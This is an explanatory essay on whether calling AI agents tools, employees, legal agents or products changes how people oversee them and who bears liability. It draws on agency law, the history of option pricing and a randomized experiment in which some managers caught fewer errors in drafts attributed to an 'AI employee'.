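# How calling AI agents workers, employees or tools changes the way they are overseen

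## What it means to call an AI agent a worker, a tool, an agent or a product

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, editing files or buying goods, to reach a goal someone has set. People describe this software in several ways that are hard to reconcile. Many companies call it a tool. Others call it an AI employee and give it a name, a job title and a place on the organisational chart. Vendors sell it as a product, or as labour. Lawyers argue over whether it can act for its user the way a broker acts for a client, and statisticians enter it in the national accounts as an asset. The choice of description may affect oversight, meaning how people check the system's work, limit what it can do, and correct or stop it. It may also affect who pays when the system gets something wrong and whether firms use it in place of people.

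### One invoice system, four descriptions

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study of managers in finance and human resources, describes an imaginary mid-sized firm whose finance department uses an AI agent called Heath Ledger to handle the bills the firm owes. When an invoice arrives, the software extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo noting anything odd, such as a missing order number or a mismatched price. For routine invoices, it recommends approving, rejecting or holding. It can also send the file to the budget holder, ask for missing documents, or add the invoice to the next payment run without human involvement, but it cannot release the money until a human manager signs.

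Suppose Heath Ledger, the AI agent, matches an invoice to the wrong purchase order and recommends approval. The manager signs, and $40,000 goes to a company with no claim to it. The firm still owes the right supplier, whether it calls the software a worker or a tool. But the label might change who should have caught the mistake and who bears the loss in the end.

If the system is called a tool, the payment is the manager's own work. She used software to prepare it, as she might have used a spreadsheet. Her colleagues would expect her to have checked the match before signing, so within the firm the mistake is hers. If the money belonged to a client, the client might sue for negligence, which requires a duty to take care, conduct below the required standard, and foreseeable harm as a result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law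 for new technology, published a statement on how existing law deals with harm from AI. Whittaker, who contributed to the statement as a member of its expert group, writes in his summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or for failing to test or validate its output.

Calling the system an employee makes its manager a supervisor. People expect employees to check their own work before submitting it, and when a mistake gets through, they look first at whoever drafted it. If Heath Ledger were a human clerk whose carelessness injured an outsider, the firm would be vicariously liable, meaning responsible for its employee's wrong even if the firm itself had done nothing wrong. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* gives the American version, which covers only what employees do within the scope of their employment.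 The firm could then retrain or dismiss the clerk. Very little of this applies to software. Whittaker reports that under English law nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because AI is not a legal person. The firm can be vicariously liable for the human manager who used it wrongfully, but that depends on what she did or failed to check.

Describing Heath Ledger as the firm's legal agent brings in another body of rules. A legal agent is a person or company that agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under current law, Heath Ledger cannot be one. If it could, the firm would set the limits of its authority, say invoices under $50,000, and Heath Ledger would owe the firm loyalty and reasonable care, including care in matching invoices. Its acts within those limits would count as the firm's. If it went beyond them, the firm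 could try to recover its loss from Heath Ledger, which has no money to repay it, and might also try to disown the transaction. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the usual arguments of a principal in that position, which are that there was never any agency or that the legal agent went beyond its authority.

Under the last description, the agent is a product that the firm bought from a vendor. The vendor should have tested it before selling it, and the firm should have tried it out before trusting it with invoices. Product liability makes a maker or seller responsible for harm from a defective product, often without any proof of carelessness. In England, it would not help the firm recover the misdirected payment. According to Whittaker, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only when a manufacturer has built it into something physical, such as a robot, though the Law Commission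 intends to review this. The payment also falls outside the Act because it is neither an injury nor damage to property. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may well cap what the vendor owes.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists and lawyers used the word "agent" long before anyone sold an AI agent, and they mean different things by it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the two definitions. In the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, a rational agent is something that picks the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge its makers built in. A chess program meets this definition, which doesn't require an agent to consent to anything or be loyal to anyone.

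The law defines an agent by its relationship with a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The American Law Institute's Restatement of the law of agency, a summary of US common law that courts often follow, requires both to agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Third parties who deal with the legal agent also need to know whether the principal will honour the deal. Much of the doctrine is about what each of these people could reasonably believe. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. The assistant probably had authority to spend the extra, because a reasonable person with the same instructions and deadline could have thought so. It is hard to see how a court would apply this test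 of reasonable belief to an AI agent.

In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott argues that software cannot be a legal agent. A principal or legal agent must be a legal person, which includes companies and governments but excludes a computer program, because a program cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The program is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic", a detour unconnected with the job. DeMott argues that the user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse, even if nobody foresaw the malfunction. In American legislation, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes the same position. It defines the term "electronic agent", but the official commentary describes such an agent as a machine and the tool of the person using it.

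Chopra and White concluded in 2011 that the law would eventually have to grant legal personhood to artificial agents as these grew more independent, and Jonathan Zittrain has called for people to take "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Desai and Riedl, who cite both, think this is a mistake because a program with legal personality could shield the people behind it from liability. They would keep agency law as a list of harms to avoid and have engineers build the limits into the software. The limit that stops Heath Ledger from releasing payments is of this kind, since it depends on the software's permissions and not on loyalty.

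### Labour and capital

Economists distinguish between labour and capital. Labour is the work people do in production, usually for wages. Capital is the stock of things that people have already produced, such as machines, buildings and software, and that a firm uses repeatedly to produce something else. AI does not fit neatly into either category. *AI and the Economy* (2026) observes that a firm can own and accumulate AI as it does capital, yet AI increasingly does the cognitive work that economists have always counted as labour. The paper calls this "synthetic labor".

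National statisticians classify AI as capital. In *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts endorsed treating it as a type of computer software, within the asset class that also includes databases, even though the paper describes AI as a specialised program designed to run without human intervention or to replace it. If a firm licenses an AI agent, expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership, the licence can count as a fixed asset. If the firm makes regular payments without a long-term contract, it is buying a service. Neither is recorded as a wage, even if the firm's organisational chart lists the agent as an employee.

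### How a label could change oversight

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, used the word "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting it. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying so. Austin added that the words are rarely enough by themselves, because the circumstances have to be right and often other people have to do something too. Social scientists have since extended the term to descriptions that help to bring about what they describe, which is the more useful sense for AI agents. Writing "accounts payable associate" next to Heath Ledger's name does not make the agent an employee in law. The title might still lead people to treat it more like one, through what they feel responsible for, the procedures an organisation attaches to the category, and the legal rules the category triggers.

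Wiles and colleagues suggest that signing off a tool's output feels like signing one's own work, while signing off an employee's output feels like supervising somebody else's. They draw on psychological research in which people who expect others to evaluate their judgement put more effort into scrutinising what is in front of them. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles gives the example of a spreadsheet. A person who finds an error in one thinks they made a mistake, but a person who calls the spreadsheet Steve may think Steve made it. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI error that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Nobody can discipline the technology, so perceived accountability (who people think must answer) differs from enforceable accountability (who can be made to answer). The label could also have the opposite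 effect. A manager who thought of an AI agent as a new hire might check its work more closely than one who assumed that software calculates correctly.

Even if the word "employee" changed nobody's feelings, it could change which procedures a firm applies, since firms have one set of routines for staff and another for software. In the example, Heath Ledger has a job description and monthly performance reviews, and colleagues reach it through a shared inbox instead of prompting it themselves. A monthly review might turn up a run of mismatched invoices that no single user would have noticed, but a shared inbox might leave each user less aware of how the agent reached a recommendation. Both effects would come from the procedures themselves, which the firm could also apply to something it called a tool. Wiles and colleagues expect the employee label to matter mainly where a firm has backed it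 with formal structure of this sort, since elsewhere managers may dismiss it as empty talk.

Titles already have some legal force among humans. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a Massachusetts case DeMott discusses, a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man who had an e-mail address at Recovery Express, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The railway tried to hold Recovery Express to the deal under the doctrine of apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for it. The court refused, because an e-mail address shows only some connection to the company. DeMott notes that a title is different, since it indicates the kind of thing its holder may do. So a firm that introduces a person as its head of payments may have to honour that person's promises. But courts decide whether an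 agency relationship exists by looking for assent and control, whatever the parties call it. In *Batzel v. Smith*, which DeMott also discusses, a sponsor who had given a website operator $8,000 was not liable for what the operator published, because the sponsor had no right to control it.

### The rival explanation

What a system can do may determine both what firms call it and how managers oversee it. Firms may call a system an employee because it does what employees do, and a tool because somebody has to operate it. Heath Ledger, for example, can schedule an invoice with nobody watching, which a spreadsheet cannot do. If managers oversee the two differently, that difference in ability might be the whole explanation, and the label might have no effect of its own.

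There is decent evidence that the underlying arrangement matters. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compared AI systems used in healthcare, finance and management. In healthcare, the software suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, while clinicians made the final decision and were accountable for it. In management, people organised their work around the system's output, which became the default instruction. What workers needed from the system varied with who had authority and who was accountable. There is a similar pattern in law. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the UK taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when running autonomously. This test depends on what the system does, so changing its name would not affect the result.

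Comparing firms that say "employee" with firms that say "tool" will not show whether the label itself changes oversight. As Wiles and colleagues point out, organisations choose both the systems they deploy and the words they use for them, so any difference in oversight could come from either. A better test holds the work fixed and varies the label at random. If managers reviewing identical documents catch a different share of errors depending on what they believe about the author, the label affects oversight; if the share stays the same, it is more plausible that differences between firms come from the systems. A second useful test would keep the name and change what the software has permission to do. A company that renames a system without altering its permissions or review procedures offers a rougher version of the first test, provided that nothing else changed in the same month.

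Even in a well-controlled experiment, people may take "employee" as a hint that the software is more capable. The label would then have a real effect, but by changing their beliefs about the software's ability rather than their sense of whose job it is to check. Researchers can address this by asking participants how good they think the system is, or by telling everyone the same error rate. A court dispute can't be rerun with a different label, so the best available evidence is the judge's reasoning and whether it would still hold if the parties had called the system something else.

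## Evidence from finance that descriptions can change what they describe

Sociologists have long asked whether a description can change the thing it describes. They did much of this work on financial markets, where exchanges record prices every day and researchers can check whether prices moved towards a theory after traders adopted it. The two most relevant cases are a formula that Chicago traders used to price options and the industry categories that stock analysts use to sort companies. The categories are closer to words like "employee" and "tool", but the evidence about them has turned out to be much weaker.

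### Callon's thesis

The French sociologist Michel Callon wrote in 1998 that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". By economics he meant any activity aimed at understanding, analysing or equipping markets, inside or outside universities. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006), a history of financial theory and its effects on markets, illustrates the idea with the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. When farmers shipped wheat in sacks, each sack belonged to its grower until it reached the final buyer. After railways and steam-powered grain elevators began mixing wheat from many farms in giant bins, owners instead held receipts for a quantity of a grade, such as "No. 2 white winter wheat". Traders could then sign futures contracts before the wheat was harvested, fixing a price for 5,000 bushels of a named grade to be delivered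 on a later date. This trade depended on the grades, but also on accurate scales and inspectors who were hard to bribe.

A legal category also shaped the market. US law treated a futures contract that could be settled only in cash as a wager, and gambling was illegal in Illinois and most other states. Traders seldom wanted the grain, but the exchanges kept delivery possible because that was the main thing separating their business from gambling. They had to design the contract to fall outside the legal definition of a wager, because calling it something else would not have been enough.

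In *MacKenzie's Engine*, a review of the book, Healy (2006) warns that a claim like Callon's may be too easy to satisfy. Halley's Comet would exist without people, but a market exists only because people act together, so in a trivial sense people "perform" every market. MacKenzie addresses this by distinguishing several grades of performativity.

In the weakest kind of performativity, called generic, traders, regulators or other participants use a piece of economics. In effective performativity, that use also changes what happens, which can't be established just by observing that people use the theory. MacKenzie cites two critics, Mirowski and Nik-Khah, who in effect suggested that the US auctions of communications spectrum would have turned out much the same without the game theory used in them. Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, is a kind of effective performativity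 in which using the theory makes the economy more like the theory. Barnes's model for this was social status, as when an absolute monarch makes Robin Hood an outlaw by declaring him one. In counterperformativity, using the theory makes the economy less like the theory.

The same distinctions apply to AI agents. A firm that lists its invoice software as an employee is using the word generically, and the use becomes effective only if somebody treats the software differently as a result. If managers then relied on the software to check its own work when it was unable to, the label would be counterperformative, because it would have made the software even less like a competent clerk.

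MacKenzie originally called Barnesian performativity "Austinian". Mäki, in *Saving Austin from MacKenzie*, objects to stretching Austin's word "performative" this far, because it leaves fewer words for the ways economics and the economy are related. He has a point, since publishing a formula doesn't change prices until people trade on it. But the choice of term doesn't affect the causal question of whether using the formula changes prices.

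### The option pricing formula

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset such as a share at a set price on or before a given date. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published their theory of what options should cost in 1973. The theory relies on finding a combination of other assets that pays exactly what the option pays.

Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $110 or $90 in a month. An option to buy it then for $100 will pay $10 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. Someone could get the same result by buying half a share for $50, borrowing $45 to do so (ignoring interest). If the share rises, the half is worth $55, which leaves $10 after repaying the loan. If it falls, the half is worth $45, which leaves nothing. This position costs $5 to set up, so the option should cost $5 too. If the option traded at $7, anyone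 could sell it, buy the half-share with the loan, and keep $2 whatever happened. Trading on a price discrepancy like this for a profit with little or no risk is called arbitrage.

Real share prices can take many values, so the full model has the investor adjust the shareholding continuously. For a simple call option on a share that pays no dividend, the resulting price is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

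where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the price at which the holder may buy, r the interest rate and T the time left in years. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and σ is the share's volatility, or how much its price fluctuates. A trader can look up the other inputs but has to estimate volatility, and the option's calculated price depends heavily on that estimate. For a six-month option to buy a $37.50 share at $40, with interest at 5%, the formula gives $2.53 if volatility is 30% a year and $3.59 if it is 40%.

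The model also assumes that trading costs nothing, that investors can freely borrow shares to sell, that they borrow and lend money at the same interest rate, and that their trades do not move prices. These assumptions were far from market conditions in the early 1970s.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, the year the theory appeared. Black sold traders printed sheets of the model's prices that they could carry onto the trading floor. Traders used the model for "spreading", which meant comparing options and buying those that looked cheap by the formula while selling those that looked expensive. At first the formula fitted market prices only approximately. According to MacKenzie, the fit improved rapidly during the 1970s, and when the financial economist Mark Rubinstein tested it on Chicago prices from 1976–78, it was good by the standards of social science. The fit improved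 further in the early 1980s for options on stock-market indices.

The gap between market prices and the formula is hard to express as a single number. Nobody can observe volatility directly, so the formula does not give a unique price to compare with the market's. The market price can be unclear too. Rubinstein recorded one case in which the same Polaroid option traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the shares stayed at $37.50. He used weighted averages and left out trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of the day, when he thought other pressures distorted prices. This was sensible, but it made the test depend partly on his judgement of what a normal price was.

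MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory*, a history of the exchange, argue that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it discovered patterns that were already there. This arbitrage, called spreading, is the more convincing mechanism because it acts directly on prices. Buying options that are cheap relative to the formula and selling expensive ones pushes their prices towards the formula's values, and MacKenzie points out that this would have reduced the discrepancies Rubinstein was measuring.

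MacKenzie and Millo also credit economics with restoring the legitimacy of derivatives, which are contracts, such as options and futures, whose value depends on another asset. That legitimacy had suffered badly in the first half of the twentieth century. The derivatives market was tiny in 1970. By December 2002 the contracts outstanding worldwide totalled $165.6 trillion, according to MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, although his later book advises dividing such totals by about 100 for a realistic market value. The growth shows how widely people came to use derivatives, but it is little evidence of how much of that growth the theory caused.

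On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones industrial average fell by 22.6%. The S&P 500 index fell by about 20%, and futures on it, which should have moved in step, fell by 29%. After the crash, the formula fitted option prices much less well. The formula can be run backwards to find the volatility implied by an option's price, and in the model every option on the same asset should imply the same volatility. Since 1987 the implied volatility has varied systematically with the price at which the holder may buy or sell, a pattern called the volatility skew. Options that protect against a large fall have tended to imply the highest volatility, which means they cost more than they would under the formula. Traders still use the theory's methods and vocabulary but have adapted the original model in many ways.

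MacKenzie uses the 1987 crash to answer the objection that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. If that were true, the formula should have kept fitting prices after the crash. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because traders may always have followed the best account of risk they had, and learned from the crash that large falls were more likely than the model assumed. MacKenzie himself says that certainty about causes of this kind tends to be hard to reach.

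The crash may also have been a case of counterperformativity. In the 1980s many institutions bought portfolio insurance, an application of option theory meant to keep their investments from falling below a set value. It typically required them to sell as prices fell. One investor can do this without much effect on the market, but when many do it at once they push prices down further, and the theory's assumption that trades do not move prices fails. Portfolio insurance might therefore have helped to end the period in which the theory fitted the market. MacKenzie concludes that nobody can determine how much it worsened the crash.

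### Whether a false theory can make itself true

The option case bears on a dispute among management scholars. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005), in *Economics Language and Assumptions*, argued that economic theories can become self-fulfilling even when they start out false, through institutional design, social norms and language. For example, a company that assumes its staff are selfish may watch them closely and pay them for narrow results, and the staff may then start to behave selfishly. Felin and Foss (2009), in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, replied that objective reality and human nature limit this effect, because people who act on a false theory will often find that it doesn't work.

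MacKenzie's view of options is closer to Felin and Foss's than it may seem. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake, so that their formula gave double the correct price, and that everyone adopted it. In the example above, the option would then trade at $10, and anyone could sell it, set up the matching position for $5 and keep the difference. Buyers would keep losing money until they stopped using the formula. He concludes that widespread use could make most wrong formulas true only for a while, if at all.

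How long a false description lasts therefore depends partly on how much money people lose by acting on it. False labels can probably last longer than false prices. Whoever spots a wrong option price can profit from it, but nobody can easily profit by showing that a piece of software is not really an employee. If the label leads to worse checking, the firm will lose money on the errors, but it may well blame the software or the manager and keep the job title.

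MacKenzie does not simply speak of self-fulfilling prophecies, because the phrase suggests that models have their effects only through belief. A model built into procedures, algorithms and equipment can also affect users who doubt it or have never heard of it. The routines that a firm attaches to the word "employee" could work the same way.

### Share prices and industry categories

Ezra Zuckerman's *The Categorical Imperative* (1999) treats companies as products, industries as product categories, and Wall Street's securities analysts as critics. Analysts tend to specialise, so a company that presents itself as a chemicals firm would expect coverage from the analysts who follow chemicals. If they ignore it, Zuckerman reasoned, investors do not see it as a chemicals firm, and fewer of them will want its shares. He examined American firms from 1985 to 1994 and found that those without coverage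 from their own industries' analysts traded at what he called an illegitimacy discount.

Zuckerman found an association between analysts neglecting a firm and investors paying less for it, but both may have the same causes. If classification itself affected price, two similar businesses would be priced differently because outsiders had classified them differently. That would be close to what we want to know about AI agents, which is whether the name we give them changes how they are overseen.

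Research on diversified companies, which operate in several industries and often trade at a discount, shows how such a mistake can arise. *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* compared what firms were worth, relative to a standard valuation, before and after mergers. The acquiring firms' relative value fell by about 6% over the two years around the purchase. This drop need not be a penalty for mixing businesses, because the firms they bought had already been trading at an average discount of about 9% in their last year of independence. Adding a discounted business to an ordinary one lowers the combined relative value even if investors have nothing against the mixture.

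*Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) Categorical Imperative* (2021) failed to reproduce two of the original study's three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared, the replication traced the inconsistency to a coding error in the original study and to differences between data sets on analysts. It also tested the theory under a broad set of plausible assumptions and in a later period, and the results were not robust. The 1999 discount is therefore weak evidence that investors penalise firms that fit categories badly, though the replication doesn't prove that investors ignore categories.

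In *Structural Incoherence and Stock Market Activity* (2004), Zuckerman found that hard-to-classify shares traded more often, in greater volume and at more volatile prices just after American firms announced first-quarter earnings. That could happen if investors disagreed about what the news meant, even if the shares were not cheaper on average. In *The Categorical Imperative Revisited* (2017), he argues that categories help people sort through possible deals, and that the pressure to fit a category depends on what the audience wants and how it judges value. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can attribute a missing discount to the audience.

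### A test for the effects of a description

To credit a description with an effect, one should be able to show that behaviour changed after people adopted it, explain who acted differently because of it and how that produced the change, and rule out other causes. The evidence for the option formula is strong on the first two points, since prices moved towards the prices it gave while traders were using it to decide what to buy and sell. It is weaker on the third, because traders may also have been learning about risk. Zuckerman proposed a believable mechanism, but the replication casts doubt on whether there was a discount to explain.

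When the only evidence is historical, the hardest part is ruling out other causes. Nobody could have run an experiment with two Chicago options exchanges and given the formula to only one.

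## An experiment that gave managers the same drafts under three labels

With AI agents, researchers can give people the same work under different labels, an experiment that was impossible in Chicago. Earlier studies of this kind asked for opinions. In 2020 Epstein and colleagues found that describing the AI system behind a portrait as an agent rather than a tool changed how people divided credit and responsibility for the picture. In 2022 Langer and colleagues found that calling a decision-making system an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence affected how complex people thought it was and how far they trusted it. Neither study measured how carefully people checked a system's work.

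Wiles and colleagues measured it in the study that introduced Heath Ledger. Wiles is at Boston University, and her three co-authors are at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group. According to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), she first heard of the practice at a conference, from two human resources executives who saw it as a way to get more work done and keep their companies ahead of others.

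The researchers have revised the paper since a detailed draft of March 2026. In its best-known result, some managers caught fewer errors when they believed an AI employee had produced the work. The drop was 16% in the March draft and in the July version that HCAMag covered, and 17% in a later version by Wiles and colleagues.

### Firms that already put AI agents on a chart

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, recruited through a commercial network of professionals. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisational chart or a "work chart", a newer kind of diagram that can include both people and software. The paid panel is not a random sample of firms, so the 23% is a rough guide to how common the practice is.

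Among managers at companies that put AI agents on an organisation chart, 76% said their company described AI as a tool, compared with 56% of managers elsewhere. In the same group, 51% said their company described AI as a teammate, and more than a quarter said it had no clear position on AI. Many of these managers had probably heard several descriptions of AI at work before the experiment began.

Managers who reported AI agents on a chart were also more likely to work at companies with more than 10,000 employees (31% against 17% of the rest), and were more junior on average. They were slightly more likely to say that they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%), although the experiment would suggest the opposite.

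### The task and the three descriptions

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed a simple attention check, which left 813. Each manager received five documents with planted errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budget documents.

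The researchers gave all the managers the same drafts but randomly assigned each manager to one of three descriptions of where the drafts came from. One group read that they had used an AI tool they had recently started working with. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had joined their team six months earlier, reported directly to them and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The third group read the same about Alex, a human employee, and also that Alex was a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere.

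To score the reviews, the researchers used a measure called F1, which combines two others. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager found. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Her recall is 8/20, or 0.40, her precision is 8/12, or about 0.67, and her F1 score is 0.50. If she had flagged every line, her recall would have been perfect, but her very low precision would have given her a poor F1 score. A manager therefore needs to find errors without raising many false alarms to score well.

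The managers then decided whether to escalate by asking for another reviewer. When asking had no consequences, 98% of the comparison group asked for one, so the researchers also offered a version in which a manager who asked gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Only about 45% asked on these terms. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system.

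### What changed, and for whom

Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes, though the sample was large enough to detect a big change in accuracy. The average F1 score was 0.48. The label's average effect on it was close to zero, and the standard error in the March draft implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03. Calling the software an employee probably made little difference to how well a typical manager in this sample checked its work.

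Results differed for managers whose firms already had AI agents on an organization chart. The table gives the average under the AI tool label, with the estimated change under the AI employee label in brackets.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on a chart | AI agents on a chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.48 (−0.004) | 0.49 (+0.015) | 0.44 (−0.069) |
| Asked for a second review at a possible cost | 46% (+3 points) | 45% (−3 points) | 50% (+22 points) |
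| Accountability placed on the manager | 59% (−2 points) | 62% (+0.5 points) | 51% (−9 points) |
| Accountability placed on the AI system | 14% (+3 points) | 12% (+2 points) | 19% (+8 points) |

The 16% drop in the headlines is the fall of 0.069 from 0.44 in the last column. Recall alone fell from 0.37 to about 0.30. These managers caught about seven of every 20 planted errors when they thought they had used a tool and six when they thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts. With ALEX-3, they also asked for a second review more often and held themselves less accountable.

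Wiles and colleagues had expected the label to matter mainly at such firms. But a result found in a subgroup and not in the whole sample needs more scrutiny than an average effect.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The last column is based on a small group. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms with AI agents on a chart, that is about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each label. A rise of 22 percentage points among 60 people is about 13 extra managers asking for a review. The accuracy figures are based on even fewer people, because 100 of the 813 never submitted reviewed documents. The label's effect on F1 differs by an estimated 0.084 between the two kinds of firm, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

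Researchers who compare many outcomes across many subgroups will find some differences by chance, and registering a plan in advance helps readers judge how many comparisons they intended to make. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the study's entry in a public registry, was filed three days before the experiment started. It lists five groups of outcomes, including error detection and escalation, but the analysis plan attached to it is not public. The entry describes how the researchers balanced the three groups by department, how often managers reviewed work and how often they used AI, but does not mention organisational charts. Ragnar Heil, a technologist who wrote about a later version of the paper by Wiles and colleagues, says that the split by chart was not the primary one they had registered.

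The split is still more credible than one chosen at random after the fact, because the researchers asked about charts before the experiment and have a reason to expect charts to matter. A common correction for testing several outcomes divides the usual 5% threshold by their number, which gives 1% for five. The difference in escalation between the two kinds of firm would still be significant at that threshold (p ≈ 0.004), but the difference in accuracy would not (p ≈ 0.03). The differences in accountability reach only the 10% level even without correction. The escalation result is therefore the strongest of the three, although most coverage led with the missed errors.

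Even if the subgroup effect is real, it may have little to do with organization charts. Managers were randomly assigned a label, so comparing labels within these firms is fair, but they were not randomly assigned to the firms. The researchers found that the same pattern did not appear with daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working at a large company. The draft paper has no such check for seniority, even though the managers at these firms were more junior, and junior managers may be more used to passing work to someone else. A firmer test would add AI agents to the charts of randomly chosen departments and leave them off others.

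The three descriptions also differ by more than a job title. The tool was unnamed and new to the manager, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, which might suggest a record of acceptable work. Managers in the tool group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had drafted the documents for them. Any of these details could make a manager check less carefully, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "employee". This matters less for judging what companies do, since a company that gives an AI agent a title usually gives it a name and a role too.

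Alex, the human employee, also had a name, a place on the chart and six months on the team, yet managers checked Alex's drafts no less accurately than the tool's. So these details don't always make managers check less accurately. They might still have that effect for software, because six months of service may be better evidence that a program is reliable than that a new colleague is.

Wiles and colleagues' formal comparison between ALEX-3 and Alex adds less than it seems to, because it uses the same statistical model with a different group as the baseline. It therefore gives the same estimate for accuracy (−0.084) and the same standard error. The model also assumes that the human label has the same effect at both kinds of firm, which separate estimates in the draft paper give some reason to doubt. At firms with AI agents on a chart, managers asked for a second review about 14 points less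 often for Alex's drafts than for the tool's, while at other firms they asked slightly more often.

It is also unclear why managers would check ALEX-3's work less. Wiles told HCAMag that managers did not necessarily think the work was good, but felt that checking it was "already not my job". The same article says managers tend to assume their organisation would not have assigned them a bad AI employee, which is a belief about quality. The experiment's results fit the first explanation better. Managers were no more confident in signing off ALEX-3's drafts than the tool's, and those at firms with AI agents on an organisation chart were more likely to want a second opinion. But the draft paper has no direct measure of how good managers thought the drafter was, so the second explanation could still account for part of the effect.

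### Whether a second review makes up for weaker checking

In the March draft, the researchers counted a decision as correct if a manager asked for a second review after catching fewer than half the errors, or declined one after catching more. At firms with AI agents on their organizational chart, the AI employee label raised the share of correct decisions by about 17 percentage points, and the extra requests came mostly from managers who had caught fewer than half the errors. This is evidence against the claim on Insights@Questrom, a website of Boston University's business school, that treating AI like an employee "increased unnecessary escalation".

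This does not mean that the label improved their judgement. Managers caught well under half the errors on average, so asking for a second review was usually the right choice, and anyone who asked more often would be right more often. When the researchers compared each decision with the manager's own assessment of her performance, the AI employee label brought no improvement, so there is little sign that managers asked for help because they knew they had missed something. In the later version, Wiles and colleagues call the pattern a "hot potato" effect, after the game in which players pass an object on to avoid being caught with it. They point out that asking for another review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone.

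A second reviewer could make up for the additional errors the first manager misses under the AI employee label. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and that requests for review are unrelated to how many errors the first manager missed. Under the tool label, the first manager catches 37 errors out of 100. Half of the batches go to a second reviewer, who catches about 12 more, for a total of 49. Under the AI employee label, the first manager catches 30, but 72% of the batches go to a second reviewer, who catches about 19 more, also for a total of 49.

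On these assumptions, the firm would let through the same number of errors and pay for 22 more reviews per 100 batches. If the second reviewer also relaxed on hearing that an AI employee wrote the drafts, and caught only 30% of the remaining errors, the total would fall to about 45. The experiment can't show which case is closer to reality, because nobody carried out the reviews that managers asked for. Many firms may have no second reviewer, as in the Heath Ledger example, where the manager's signature is the last check before the money leaves.

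### Who people blame and who has to answer

Even when the drafts were attributed to ALEX-3, managers at firms with AI agents on the organization chart assigned themselves more points of accountability than the software (about 42 against 27). Managers at other firms still assigned 12 points to the AI tool.

These figures measure perceived accountability. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between perceived and enforceable accountability an "accountability wedge". A manager who approves a bad budget will probably still have to explain it to her own boss. If she thought part of the responsibility lay with the software, she may have checked the budget less carefully before approving it.

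In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The question could be useful if it leads someone to find the fault in the software, but it is a poor substitute for asking who approved the work. The experiment asked managers whom they held accountable for the documents, which could mean who introduced the errors or who approved the work. Some managers may have assigned points to the AI system because it had introduced the errors, without thinking that this excused them from finding those errors.

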